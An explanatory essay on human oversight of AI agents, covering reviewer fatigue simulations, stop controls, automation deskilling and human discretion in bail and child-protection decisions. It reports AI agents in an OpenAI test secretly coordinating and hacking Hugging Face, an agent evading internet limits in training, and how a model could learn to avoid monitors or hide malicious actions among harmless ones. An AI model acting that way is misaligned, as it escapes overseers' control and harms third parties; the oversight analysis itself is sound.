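If attention runs out, each unnecessary question uses up some of what a later one will need. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turned this into a simulation. Let *r* be the chance that a reviewer catches a dangerous action when it is the *n*th request she sees. For a reviewer who can handle 25 requests,

*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − 25))

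She catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request, after which her catch rate falls by two percentage points with each request. It reaches 50% at the 50th request and stays at 20% from the 65th onward.

Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, with the dangerous ones spread evenly among them. If the reviewer sees all 100, she catches about 56% of the dangerous ones. Now suppose a guardrail approves 60 requests automatically and sends her the other 40, which include 90% of the dangerous ones. She is still fairly fresh and catches 94% of the dangerous requests that reach her, so together they catch about 85%. Even if the guardrail approved 40% of the dangerous requests, the two would still catch slightly more than she would alone.

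Turan ran the model on 125 deliberately difficult agent actions, using a real language model to decide which ones to escalate.

| Requests before fatigue begins | Danger let through if a person sees everything | Danger let through at the best setting | Share of actions sent to a person at that setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 56% | 64% |
| 25 | 57% | 42% | 64% |
| 50 | 39% | 22% | 72% |

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions let the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless requests. A guard that escalated 26% of routine actions kept the attacker out until there had been about 100 harmless requests.

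These results are not evidence about real reviewers, because Turan chose the numbers in the formula instead of fitting them to data from people. He also points out that the main result follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire. The model has no rest breaks, and it assumes the reviewer starts out perfect.

Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% later on. If they had stayed as fresh as they were at the start, they would have caught roughly three times as many late in the session, but they would still have missed five out of six. Sending people fewer requests is worthwhile, but it cannot make approval reliable if fresh reviewers also fail.

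### What people do with better questions

Defenders of human judgement can reply that these experiments tested a bad question. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so the same people evidently read some requests and disagree with them. A plan describes the work in ordinary language before any of it has happened, and the user can compare it directly with what she wanted.

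A 39% rejection rate shows that users engage with plans, but not necessarily that they can spot dangerous ones, since they may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design. Approving a plan also doesn't settle what the agent will do if it runs into an obstacle. At PocketOS, a plan to fix the credential mismatch would have looked harmless. Plan approval therefore also needs a rule that the agent must check with the user before departing from the plan. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 59% of developers who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they had asked wanted such a check-in, compared with 34% of the others.

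Clear wording may improve decisions about single actions too. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any recipient or amount. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 people who judged every action blocked these seven 59.6% of the time and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

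That is more than four times the testers' rate, but wording was not the only difference. Overreach was common in Yan's study, making up more than a third of the actions, and nobody had time to tire. Some of the apparent mistakes were also matters of preference. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which Yan counted as overreach but many travellers would welcome. Only seven let it announce publicly that the user was away.

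Two other groups in the experiment had less encouraging results. In one, a model screened the actions first and passed ten on to people for approval, including all seven that exceeded the task. People still approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions. Showing people mostly actions they should refuse is evidently not enough if they cannot tell, or do not mind, that an action exceeds the task.

In the other group, people set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Overall, they blocked about 40% of all overreach.

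Defenders also point out that people may supervise in other ways as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed Claude Code use before auto mode existed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40%. Over a similar range, the share of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping) in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users replace approval with active monitoring.

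The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Someone who approves each step can redirect the agent by refusing, so a user who stops approving each step has to interrupt more often to have the same influence. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same rise as a sign that experienced users do not step in much more often. Most interruptions had little to do with danger. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). An interruption also comes after the action has begun, which is too late to stop a deletion that takes a single call.

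### People or the questions they get

Warning people to be careful is unlikely to help much, since knowing about the risk doesn't seem to make developers review actions more closely. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long each person had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more unexamined approvals than others for six of the seven types of action.

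What developers see before approving an action seems to matter more. Those who habitually inspected *diffs*, line-by-line displays of what has changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets. General carefulness with code made no such difference, which suggests that a concrete view of the change helps, and not just that these developers are more careful people.

The fault therefore lies mostly in the task. An approver typically has seconds to predict the effect of an obscure command, one of dozens or hundreds that day, after approving almost all the earlier ones. Designers can fix much of this by showing the effect instead of the command, stating whether it can be undone, and asking for approval less often. But an approver who sees one dangerous request a month will still miss some, however clear the screen is, just as radiologists and baggage screeners miss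 rare targets even though their jobs are built around finding them.

Approval is most useful when a request is ambiguous, but none of these experiments tested it properly on ambiguous requests. Anthropic's testers judged commands that were dangerous whoever had asked for them, so knowing their own intent gave them no advantage over the classifier. In the stress test where auto mode missed 81% of unsafe actions, the danger depended entirely on whose jobs and branches the user had in mind. A prompt reading "Delete 14 jobs, three of them belonging to other people?" would show the user whose jobs were affected, and only the user knows whether that was the intent. Nobody has yet measured how often users would answer such a prompt correctly.

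A company that relies on approval as its final safeguard can measure how often its reviewers miss dangerous commands, much as Anthropic did. It can occasionally replace an approval prompt with one for a dangerous command that will never run, count the refusals, and tell reviewers afterwards what they missed. Planting these commands in short bursts would also copy the one remedy that worked for Wolfe's searchers, but reviewers would refuse more safe work.

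## Stopping or taking over a running system

If an approver misses a bad action, or is never asked about it, someone may still be able to stop the system or take it over while it is doing harm. That person can see the action's real effects, which the approver could only predict, but first has to notice that something is wrong. Laws and safety policies often require an emergency stop, but having one does little to help people notice the problem.

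### Five steps, one button

Suppose an agent is correcting addresses in a company's customer database, one record a second, and at two o'clock it starts replacing correct addresses with wrong ones. The first complaint reaches an employee 40 minutes later. She spends ten minutes confirming that the agent, not a faulty website form, is causing the errors. The project belongs to another department, so she needs another 20 minutes to find a manager who will let her stop it. The agent stops within a second of her pressing the button.

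| Step | Time taken | Records damaged meanwhile | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the harm | 40 minutes | 2,400 | Software that compares a sample of changes with the originals |
| Understanding the cause | 10 minutes | 600 | A readable log of the agent's actions |
| Getting the authority to act | 20 minutes | 1,200 | Standing permission for any employee to halt the agent |
| Acting | 1 second | 1 | A stop control |
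| Reaching a safe state | Hours of repair work | None, if the agent stays stopped | A list of changed records and a copy of the old ones |

An alert after five minutes would save 2,100 of the 4,201 records, while a faster button would save at most one. The button might also shorten the third step, but only if the company has told its staff they may press it without asking and does not punish them for false alarms.

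Intervention prevents harm only if the first four steps take less time than the harm does. At PocketOS, the whole loss took nine seconds. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) worried that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond.

### What a stop can damage

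Stopping an agent partway through a task is safe only if the half-finished state is safe. Suppose an agent is paying 3,000 salaries and someone halts it after about 1,200. Unless the company knows exactly which payments went through, restarting the run will pay some people twice, and cancelling it will leave others unpaid. An agent that moves customer files by deleting each one from the old system before writing it to the new one can lose a file if it stops between the two steps.

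Designers can reduce this danger by providing two controls, one that halts the agent at once and one that stops it after the current step. The second control is better for the payroll but much worse for an agent about to delete a database. The person has to know what the agent is doing to choose between them, so even a well-designed stop control depends on the second step.

Stopping the agent's program may not stop its effects, because the agent may have scheduled jobs on other machines or started other agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* notes that isolating one machine may not be enough, since an agent may have access to several tools and connected services. Revoking the agent's passwords and tokens has a wider effect, but it also cuts off any legitimate program that shares them.

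A hasty stop can also destroy the evidence of what went wrong. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which is voluntary US guidance, covers incidents in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed. It recommends building ways to block or terminate agents quickly and rehearsing their use. According to the summary in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance also says that software should automatically shut down the affected run and pause similar agents, while the company keeps logs that nobody can alter. People should then verify the key facts. Before restarting, the company should test the shutdown mechanism and replay the incident to check that the new controls would have caught it. Leaders should let agents resume only when satisfied that the risk is acceptable.

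Under this guidance, software handles urgent stops and people take more time to decide whether to restart, which suits the abilities of both. The agencies also warn that recovery from an incident during training should not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect next time. For example, a model that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it could learn to avoid the monitor.

### What the person needs

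In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose four conditions that a person must meet to oversee a system effectively. She needs *causal power*, the ability to change the outcome. She needs *epistemic access*, enough knowledge of the situation to recognise the risk and know which action would reduce it. She needs *self-control*, so that she can choose any course open to her and follow it through. She also needs *fitting intentions*, which means wanting to reduce the risk and taking proper account of other people's interests.

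A stop control gives its operator only causal power, and not even that if it is broken or the organisation ignores whoever presses it. Sterz and colleagues call controls that fail in these ways "pseudo-options". Someone watching a fleet of driverless cars may have a working control but lack self-control, because the job is too dull for any normal person to stay attentive. Reacting quickly does not by itself rule out self-control, since they count a worker who hits a factory robot's stop button by reflex as acting with it.

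Overseers who mean no harm may still have reasons not to intervene. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who must both hire the best candidates and check that the hiring software is fair. If the only way to correct unfairness is to interview people who look weaker on paper, her two duties conflict. Holding overseers accountable for their decisions can make them more attentive, but an employee who has to file a report whenever she overrides the system may decide that agreeing with it is less trouble.

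Sterz and colleagues also require the first three conditions for moral responsibility. So an overseer who couldn't have known about a danger, or couldn't have prevented it, is not morally responsible for it, whatever her job description says. This is a serious objection to companies that appoint reviewers mainly to take the blame. People in that position seem to sense that they aren't responsible. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash than participants who had such a choice.

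Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge an overseer needs, because the amount differs between a factory robot and a university admissions tool. A company can therefore use their conditions to find out what an overseer lacks, but to judge whether she is good enough, it needs to measure how often she misses something. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects the conditions with job design, on the grounds that people are more likely to stay attentive and motivated in a job that stimulates them.

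### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why these conditions tend to weaken as machines improve. Engineers automate the parts of a job that they know how to specify. The operator is left with the rest, including the strangest and most difficult situations, and also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

People are bad at both monitoring an automated system and taking over from it. Bainbridge cited earlier research showing that even a motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Taking over requires skills that fade without use and knowledge of what the system is currently doing, which an operator builds up by controlling it herself. The more reliable the system, the less practice she gets and the harder the cases she has to handle. Bainbridge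 also warned that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills from years of manual work, which their successors will not have.

She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest spending on training. This is awkward for both sides of the dispute about who should have the last word. A company can't keep people as the final safeguard just by employing them, but their failures may result from a lack of practice that the company could have paid for.

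### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected because it relies on airspeed measurements, leaving two copilots to fly the plane. The captain had gone to rest a few minutes earlier.

The crew needed to do little more than hold the aircraft's attitude and engine power steady until the readings returned, which happened within about a minute. Instead, the pilot at the controls raised the nose. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone aboard died.

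The copilots noticed at once that the autopilot was off. They had full authority, working controls and, at first, time to act, but they did not understand what was happening. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the BEA, the French accident investigators, concluded in their final report (2012) that the crew never identified the stall. Neither copilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. This closely fits Bainbridge's account, since the automation had handled the easy hours and handed over control when the crew needed a skill they had never practised.

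The stall warning was also a problem. When the measured speed became very low, the aircraft's computers rejected the data and silenced the warning. It came back when the pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action appeared to cause the alarm. Better training might not have overcome that. Still, other crews of the same aircraft family had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and kept control, so people could do the job. The autopilot had disconnected because it could no longer rely on its measurements, which left no automatic safeguard to do the job for them. The accident is therefore better evidence for preparing pilots and improving displays than for removing pilots.

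Which skills people practise also matters. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots had mostly kept their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand. Their cognitive skills had declined more, and they had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed.

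### Endoscopists after three months with AI

A more recent test of whether skill fades comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks through a camera for growths in the bowel, including *adenomas*, which can become cancer. AI can highlight suspicious areas on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. For colonoscopies done without AI, they compared the three months before the system was introduced with the three months after.

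Before, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone, although its true size could be between about 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The fall persisted when the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The comparison was not randomised, and something besides skill may have changed. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been busier. In the second period they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients even with AI, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients would explain both falls, as would doctors becoming less careful whether or not the AI was on.

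If the effect is real, an organisation can't assume its staff will stay as capable as they were when tested. A hospital that measured its doctors in November and relied on them to cover for a failed AI system the following March would have overestimated their performance by more than a quarter.

### Nine days to identify an attacker

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI could have stopped them during the attack but did not know that it needed to. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that about 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity test had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that around 700 took part in the attack. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

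| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents resume contact with one another after OpenAI rebuilds the service they had used |
| 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces that unidentified AI agents attacked it |
| 17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems |
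| 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the attack |
| 23 | OpenAI's staff report that they have shut down all work using the main model's family |
| 29 | OpenAI finds and stops one more version of the model |

The alert came eight days after OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face, and OpenAI took another day to connect it to the attack. An instant stop control would not have shortened either delay. The alert came from later activity inside OpenAI's own systems, not from the attack itself, and OpenAI made the link only after finding Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them and learned that it already had.

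Satter, Seetharaman and Cai report in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* that OpenAI runs many evaluations at once and that staff sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. OpenAI told them that the article had "several inaccuracies" but did not identify any. The volume of data may be only part of the explanation. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At ten seconds each, five people could read them in a working week, or about 194 hours in total. Some would take much longer, but the larger obstacle was that nobody was reading that channel.

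Once OpenAI had noticed, its staff acted quickly. In the first hours of 20 July they shut down six workloads that the agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that the agents used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. Reaching a safe state took longer. Ten days after the alert, staff found a version of the model that they still needed to stop. An earlier attempt had failed. OpenAI had taken the agents' first message service offline and rebuilt it in early July, but by 8 July the agents were using another route through it.

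People did better at Hugging Face. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, with help from a Chinese AI model. Its staff stopped an attack that few security rules would have described in advance. But they were too slow to prevent serious damage, because the agents went from a single server process to administrative control of several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

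### Three other incidents

In June 2026 an agent accessed a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, but this came to light only in August. The delay of at least a month was long enough for any copied information to have spread beyond the reach of a stop control. At that point people can only limit any damage, by closing the security gap and warning those affected.

Intervention worked better on 20 September, when an agent in an OpenAI training run got around a restriction on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. A guardrail would not have stopped these other systems, which had broken no rule, but people did because they suspected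 a shared weakness. A training run is also unusually easy to halt, since developers save copies of the model during training. Even so, the agent had already reached the chatbot before anyone stopped it.

In the clearest human success, the maintainer of an open-source project rejected malicious code during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. Outside code normally changes nothing in a project until the maintainer accepts it, so the maintainer could take time to read the code and could refuse it without breaking anything. This was strictly an approval decision rather than an intervention, and the maintainer made it under far better conditions than a developer has when a prompt interrupts her work. A single rejection cannot show how often maintainers catch malicious code, and a maintainer who accepts it may never find out that it was malicious.

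In these cases, people were most useful when the system waited for their decision and least useful when they had to notice the problem themselves. A company that relies on human intervention should therefore spend more on detecting problems than on the controls for stopping or taking over the system, and most of that detection will have to be automatic.

### Keeping people able to intervene

Mitchell and colleagues agree with Bainbridge's diagnosis and point out another danger. Developers often use people's approvals as evidence that an agent did well, and sometimes train agents on them. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, training could produce agents that sound more confident, which reviewers would check even less.

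Their remedies address different conditions for effective oversight. To keep people attentive, companies can enforce breaks, move staff between tasks and split long monitoring shifts among several people. They can also plant known errors in an agent's work, and give a reviewer who misses them a rest or more training. To preserve their knowledge, staff can regularly do the underlying work without AI, and record their own view of a case before seeing the agent's. To keep reviewers' intentions sound, companies can separate the reviewer's job from that of anyone who benefits from approval, and drop output targets that penalise careful checking.

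Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these help, but point out that a tired or unpractised reviewer will not use them well, and that an explanation can make a wrong action look convincing.

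The third objection is that better-trained models will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that this depends on progress nobody has demonstrated, and that training on human preferences passes on the weaknesses of the people who supply them. That is a reasonable answer to someone who wants no safeguard at all, but it doesn't answer Eric Brandwine of Amazon, who would put the safeguard in access limits outside the model. A company with a fixed budget still has to ask whether an hour of unaided practice prevents more harm than an hour spent narrowing an agent's permissions.

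There is little evidence that the remedies work. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper and tested none of them, so supporting evidence has to come from other fields.

Planting errors has the strongest case, at least as a way to measure how well reviewers catch mistakes. Airports already test their screeners by projecting images of fictional weapons into luggage scans. But an accurate measurement takes many trials, since a reviewer who catches 18 of 20 planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 70% to nearly 99%. Planted errors may also help reviewers notice real ones, as bursts of common targets did for Wolfe's searchers. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of doing the job. A reviewer might learn to recognise planted errors, or assume that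 a real emergency is one.

Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who saw system errors during training became better at spotting them later, but they note that the benefits of such measures seem inconsistent. Making people think about a case before they see the machine's answer appears to reduce that answer's influence somewhat. Users like systems that work this way less, so a company may have to make this step mandatory.

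Regular practice without AI may not be enough to prevent loss of skill. In the Polish study, the centres still did 648 of 1,382 colonoscopies (47%) without AI after it was introduced. If the fall in detection was a loss of skill, this much unaided work did not prevent it. Practice may also need feedback, so that doctors learn what they missed. Casner and colleagues' results suggest that it should include diagnosing failures and planning, which pilots lost sooner than physical handling. Research on attention makes it plausible that rotation and breaks help, but their effect on people supervising agents is unknown.

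Most of these remedies are meant to help staff notice and understand problems, but a company also needs to know how long the whole response takes. It could have a test agent corrupt dummy customer records, without warning the staff on duty, and time how long they take to halt it and restore the data. If that takes 70 minutes and a real agent could do irreversible harm in 10, those staff cannot be the final safeguard for that agent, however good they are at spotting planted errors.

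## Decisions about values and the ability to decide differently

A company can measure how quickly its staff halt a runaway agent because everyone agrees that the agent should stop. Officials who decide whether to jail a defendant before trial, or whether to send an investigator to a family's home, often disagree about which decision is right. Defenders of human judgement make four main arguments that such decisions need a person even if software makes fewer measurable errors. Each argument has a serious reply.

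### Cases that no rule foresaw

Aristotle observed that laws are general and that some cases will not fit them. He used the word *equity* for correcting the law in such a case by deciding as the lawmaker would have if he had known about it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart traced a similar problem to language. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he argued that general words have a core of clear cases and an edge where their meaning is uncertain. He called this uncertainty *open texture*. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers cars, but people can reasonably disagree about bicycles.

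The argument for discretion has three premises. People who write a rule can foresee only some of the cases it will cover. Some unforeseen case will differ from the others in a way that matters. A machine that applies the rule cannot recognise a difference it was not designed to detect. If all three are true, someone must have the power to depart from the rule. For example, a council might automatically begin an eviction after three months of unpaid rent, even if the tenant missed the payments because she was in a coma.

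The third premise is the weakest. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes earlier work on models that pass a case to a person after comparing the person's accuracy with their own. A language model can also interpret a rule in light of its purpose, and might notice the tenant's coma if her file mentioned it. But a model that misjudges its own reliability will not pass on the cases it should, and it is most likely to misjudge the unfamiliar ones. Refusing to act can also do harm, because a program that refuses to decide a benefit claim leaves the claimant without money.

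### Conflicts with no correct answer to learn from

Engineers train and test a model on examples labelled with the right answer. In child protection, there may be no agreed answer to use as the label. Failing to spot an abused child is terrible, but an investigation intrudes on a family, and people who know all the facts can still disagree about how much suspicion justifies investigating.

Engineers therefore have to predict something that agencies do record. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a tool that predicts whether officials in an American county will place a child in foster care within two years. Even a perfect prediction would not show whether the placement was right. Defenders of discretion conclude that a person has to choose, because more data cannot settle a conflict of values.

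A person has to make decisions about values, but not necessarily case by case. A legislature could debate how many needless investigations it would accept to prevent one serious injury, publish the number and have software apply it. Families could then read the rule and campaign against it, which they cannot do with the private priorities of whoever is on duty. But legislators often cannot agree on a number, so they pass a law with a word such as "reasonable" in it, which leaves the choice to officials. A published number also reflects only the considerations that somebody thought to include.

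### Someone who can answer for the decision

Another argument for human judgement is that someone who may lose her freedom or her home is entitled to a decision from a person who has considered her case, could have decided otherwise and will answer for the result. Software cannot answer for its decisions, so on this view a person must decide. Some laws reflect this idea in a right to human review.

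An institution can make someone responsible for a decision without giving the person affected much of a hearing. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large American city where judges generally made bail decisions from a written report before the hearing began. The defendant appeared by video from jail, the judge typically asked no questions, and the hearing usually took less than five minutes.

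The prospect of blame can also distort decisions. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, points out that recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the predicted risk stayed the same. Albright's results suggest that a recommendation protects a judge from blame if a released defendant commits a crime.

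Accountability to voters seems to have made judges in one study more cautious without making them more accurate. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before re-election, judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

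### One mistake in every case

Sixty judges make different mistakes, but one program makes the same mistake in every similar case. Suppose the judges together would wrongly detain 500 of 10,000 defendants, and the program would wrongly detain the same number. The judges' mistakes might be spread across many kinds of people, while the program's might all fall on people without a fixed address, who would be wrongly detained each time the police arrested them.

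A uniform policy can also be harder to correct, because it removes the cases that could show it is wrong. If no judge ever releases the kind of defendant the program would detain, nobody finds out how such defendants would have behaved. Angelova and colleagues could test their algorithm only because some judges were more lenient than others.

Critics of discretion reply that scattered mistakes are unfair too. Two defendants with the same record may receive different decisions because different judges were on duty. Angelova and colleagues cite research suggesting that even a local football team's result can affect a judge's decisions. If similar cases deserve similar treatment, equality may require taking the choice away from the judge. One program is also quicker to correct than sixty people, once somebody has found the fault. A court could keep collecting evidence by releasing a few borderline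 defendants at random, but it would then have to justify letting chance decide people's liberty.

### Petrov and the *Vincennes*

Both sides of this debate often cite a military example. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had about ten minutes to judge whether the attack was real. The computer rated the alarm's reliability as "highest", and his instructions were to rely on the computer.

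Petrov reported a malfunction instead. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled that radar operators had seen no missiles, and that the alarm had passed 28 or 29 checks so cleanly that he became suspicious. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) adds that he had worked on the system's software, and that his briefings had led him to expect a massive attack, not five missiles. He was right, and *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that the satellite had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile exhaust.

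Petrov was probably not the final safeguard against nuclear war, although popular accounts credit him with preventing one. At least three higher command centres would have assessed the warning, and Soviet plans called for retaliation only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. Forden and colleagues are less certain and describe the launch arrangements of the time as unclear.

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that Iran's air force also used. An operator picked up a military identification signal, probably from a fighter on the ground, and wrongly attributed it to the airliner. The ship's combat system, Aegis, showed the aircraft climbing, but a petty officer repeatedly reported that it was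 descending towards the ship. According to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the officer advising the captain passed on these reports without checking the display in front of him. The captain had less than a minute to make the final decision.

Accounts of the mistake differ. General George Crist, who ordered the investigation, favoured stress and "scenario fulfillment" as the explanation, in which people who expect an attack reject evidence that does not fit. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018) describes a fault in how the ships' computers labelled aircraft. The airliner had received a new track number, and its old number now belonged to an American jet that was descending. When the captain asked about the old number, the answer accurately described the jet, not the airliner. If that misled the crew, better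 display design might have saved the airliner. Crist thought the last mistaken report of a descent might have been decisive, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was.

David Carlson, captain of the nearby USS *Sides*, correctly judged that the aircraft was an airliner. His radar showed it climbing, and he detected none of the emissions he would expect from a fighter. He did not tell the *Vincennes*, because he assumed that its more advanced radar gave the crew a better picture than his.

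Petrov had several advantages over the crew of the *Vincennes*. He had more time, knew the software's weaknesses and could compare its alarm with evidence from a separate radar. The captain of the *Vincennes* was in the middle of a battle and believed he might lose his ship if he waited. Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but they may not have reached that conclusion independently, so their agreement may have added little evidence that the report was correct.

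### What two cases can prove

Petrov's decision shows that a person can reject a false alarm that a system reports with high confidence, and the *Vincennes* shows that a crew can misread a correct display. Neither case provides a miss rate. Both are famous because so much was at stake, and nobody has counted the other shifts on which officers correctly or wrongly dismissed an alarm.

Even Petrov's success is ambiguous evidence of good judgement. He later put the odds that he was right at 50–50. If that was a fair reading of the evidence, an officer who made the same call in many such cases would be wrong half the time. He also believed his colleagues, who were professional soldiers trained to obey orders, would have reported an attack. If he was right about them, the safeguard depended on an unusual officer happening to be on duty.

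Engineers could also have built part of his reasoning into the system, for example by requiring radar to confirm a satellite alarm. According to Forden and colleagues, the Soviet Union apparently added a similar check the following year by assigning another satellite to watch the American missile fields from a different angle. A rule could therefore have caught this false alarm, but the designers added the second view only after a person had recognised the error without it.

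### Child-protection workers and a faulty score

Researchers need to study many decisions to find out how often overrides help. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied 11,802 reports of possible child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that gave each report a risk score from 1 to 20, and call workers used it when deciding which families to investigate. Because of a software fault, the tool sometimes displayed the wrong score. The researchers later recalculated the scores and checked whether the workers had compensated for the errors.

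The tool labelled the cases with the highest predicted risk of foster care as "mandatory" investigations, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to override the label. Workers investigated 66% of all cases with this label and 57% of those labelled by mistake. They were much better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others.

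The workers' judgement reduced the effect of the fault but didn't remove it, since they still investigated more than half of the wrongly labelled cases. Many of the scoring errors were small, so some of those families may still have been at fairly high risk. Unlike many reviewers, the workers could also consult the original records and what the caller had said, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start work after a tool arrives would do as well. Bainbridge had a similar worry about the second generation of plant operators.

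### Bail judges who overrule an algorithm

Angelova and colleagues examined 37,855 bail cases handled by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

A judge who releases more people will usually see more of them miss court or get arrested again, even if she is good at predicting who will. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Let *M* be the share of a judge's released defendants who go on to misconduct. Let *A* be the share who would have done so if the algorithm had released the same proportion of defendants, starting with the lowest risk scores. The effect of the judge's discretion is

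Δ = *M* − *A*

A positive Δ means a judge's overrides made decisions less accurate. A judge who agrees with the algorithm's ranking but prefers to release more people has a Δ of zero, so leniency alone does not raise Δ.

Nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. But the court's shift system assigned judges to cases almost at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers used the differences between the judges to estimate what would have happened if they had released nearly everyone below a given score.

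On average, judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate among people released by 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. Nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random.

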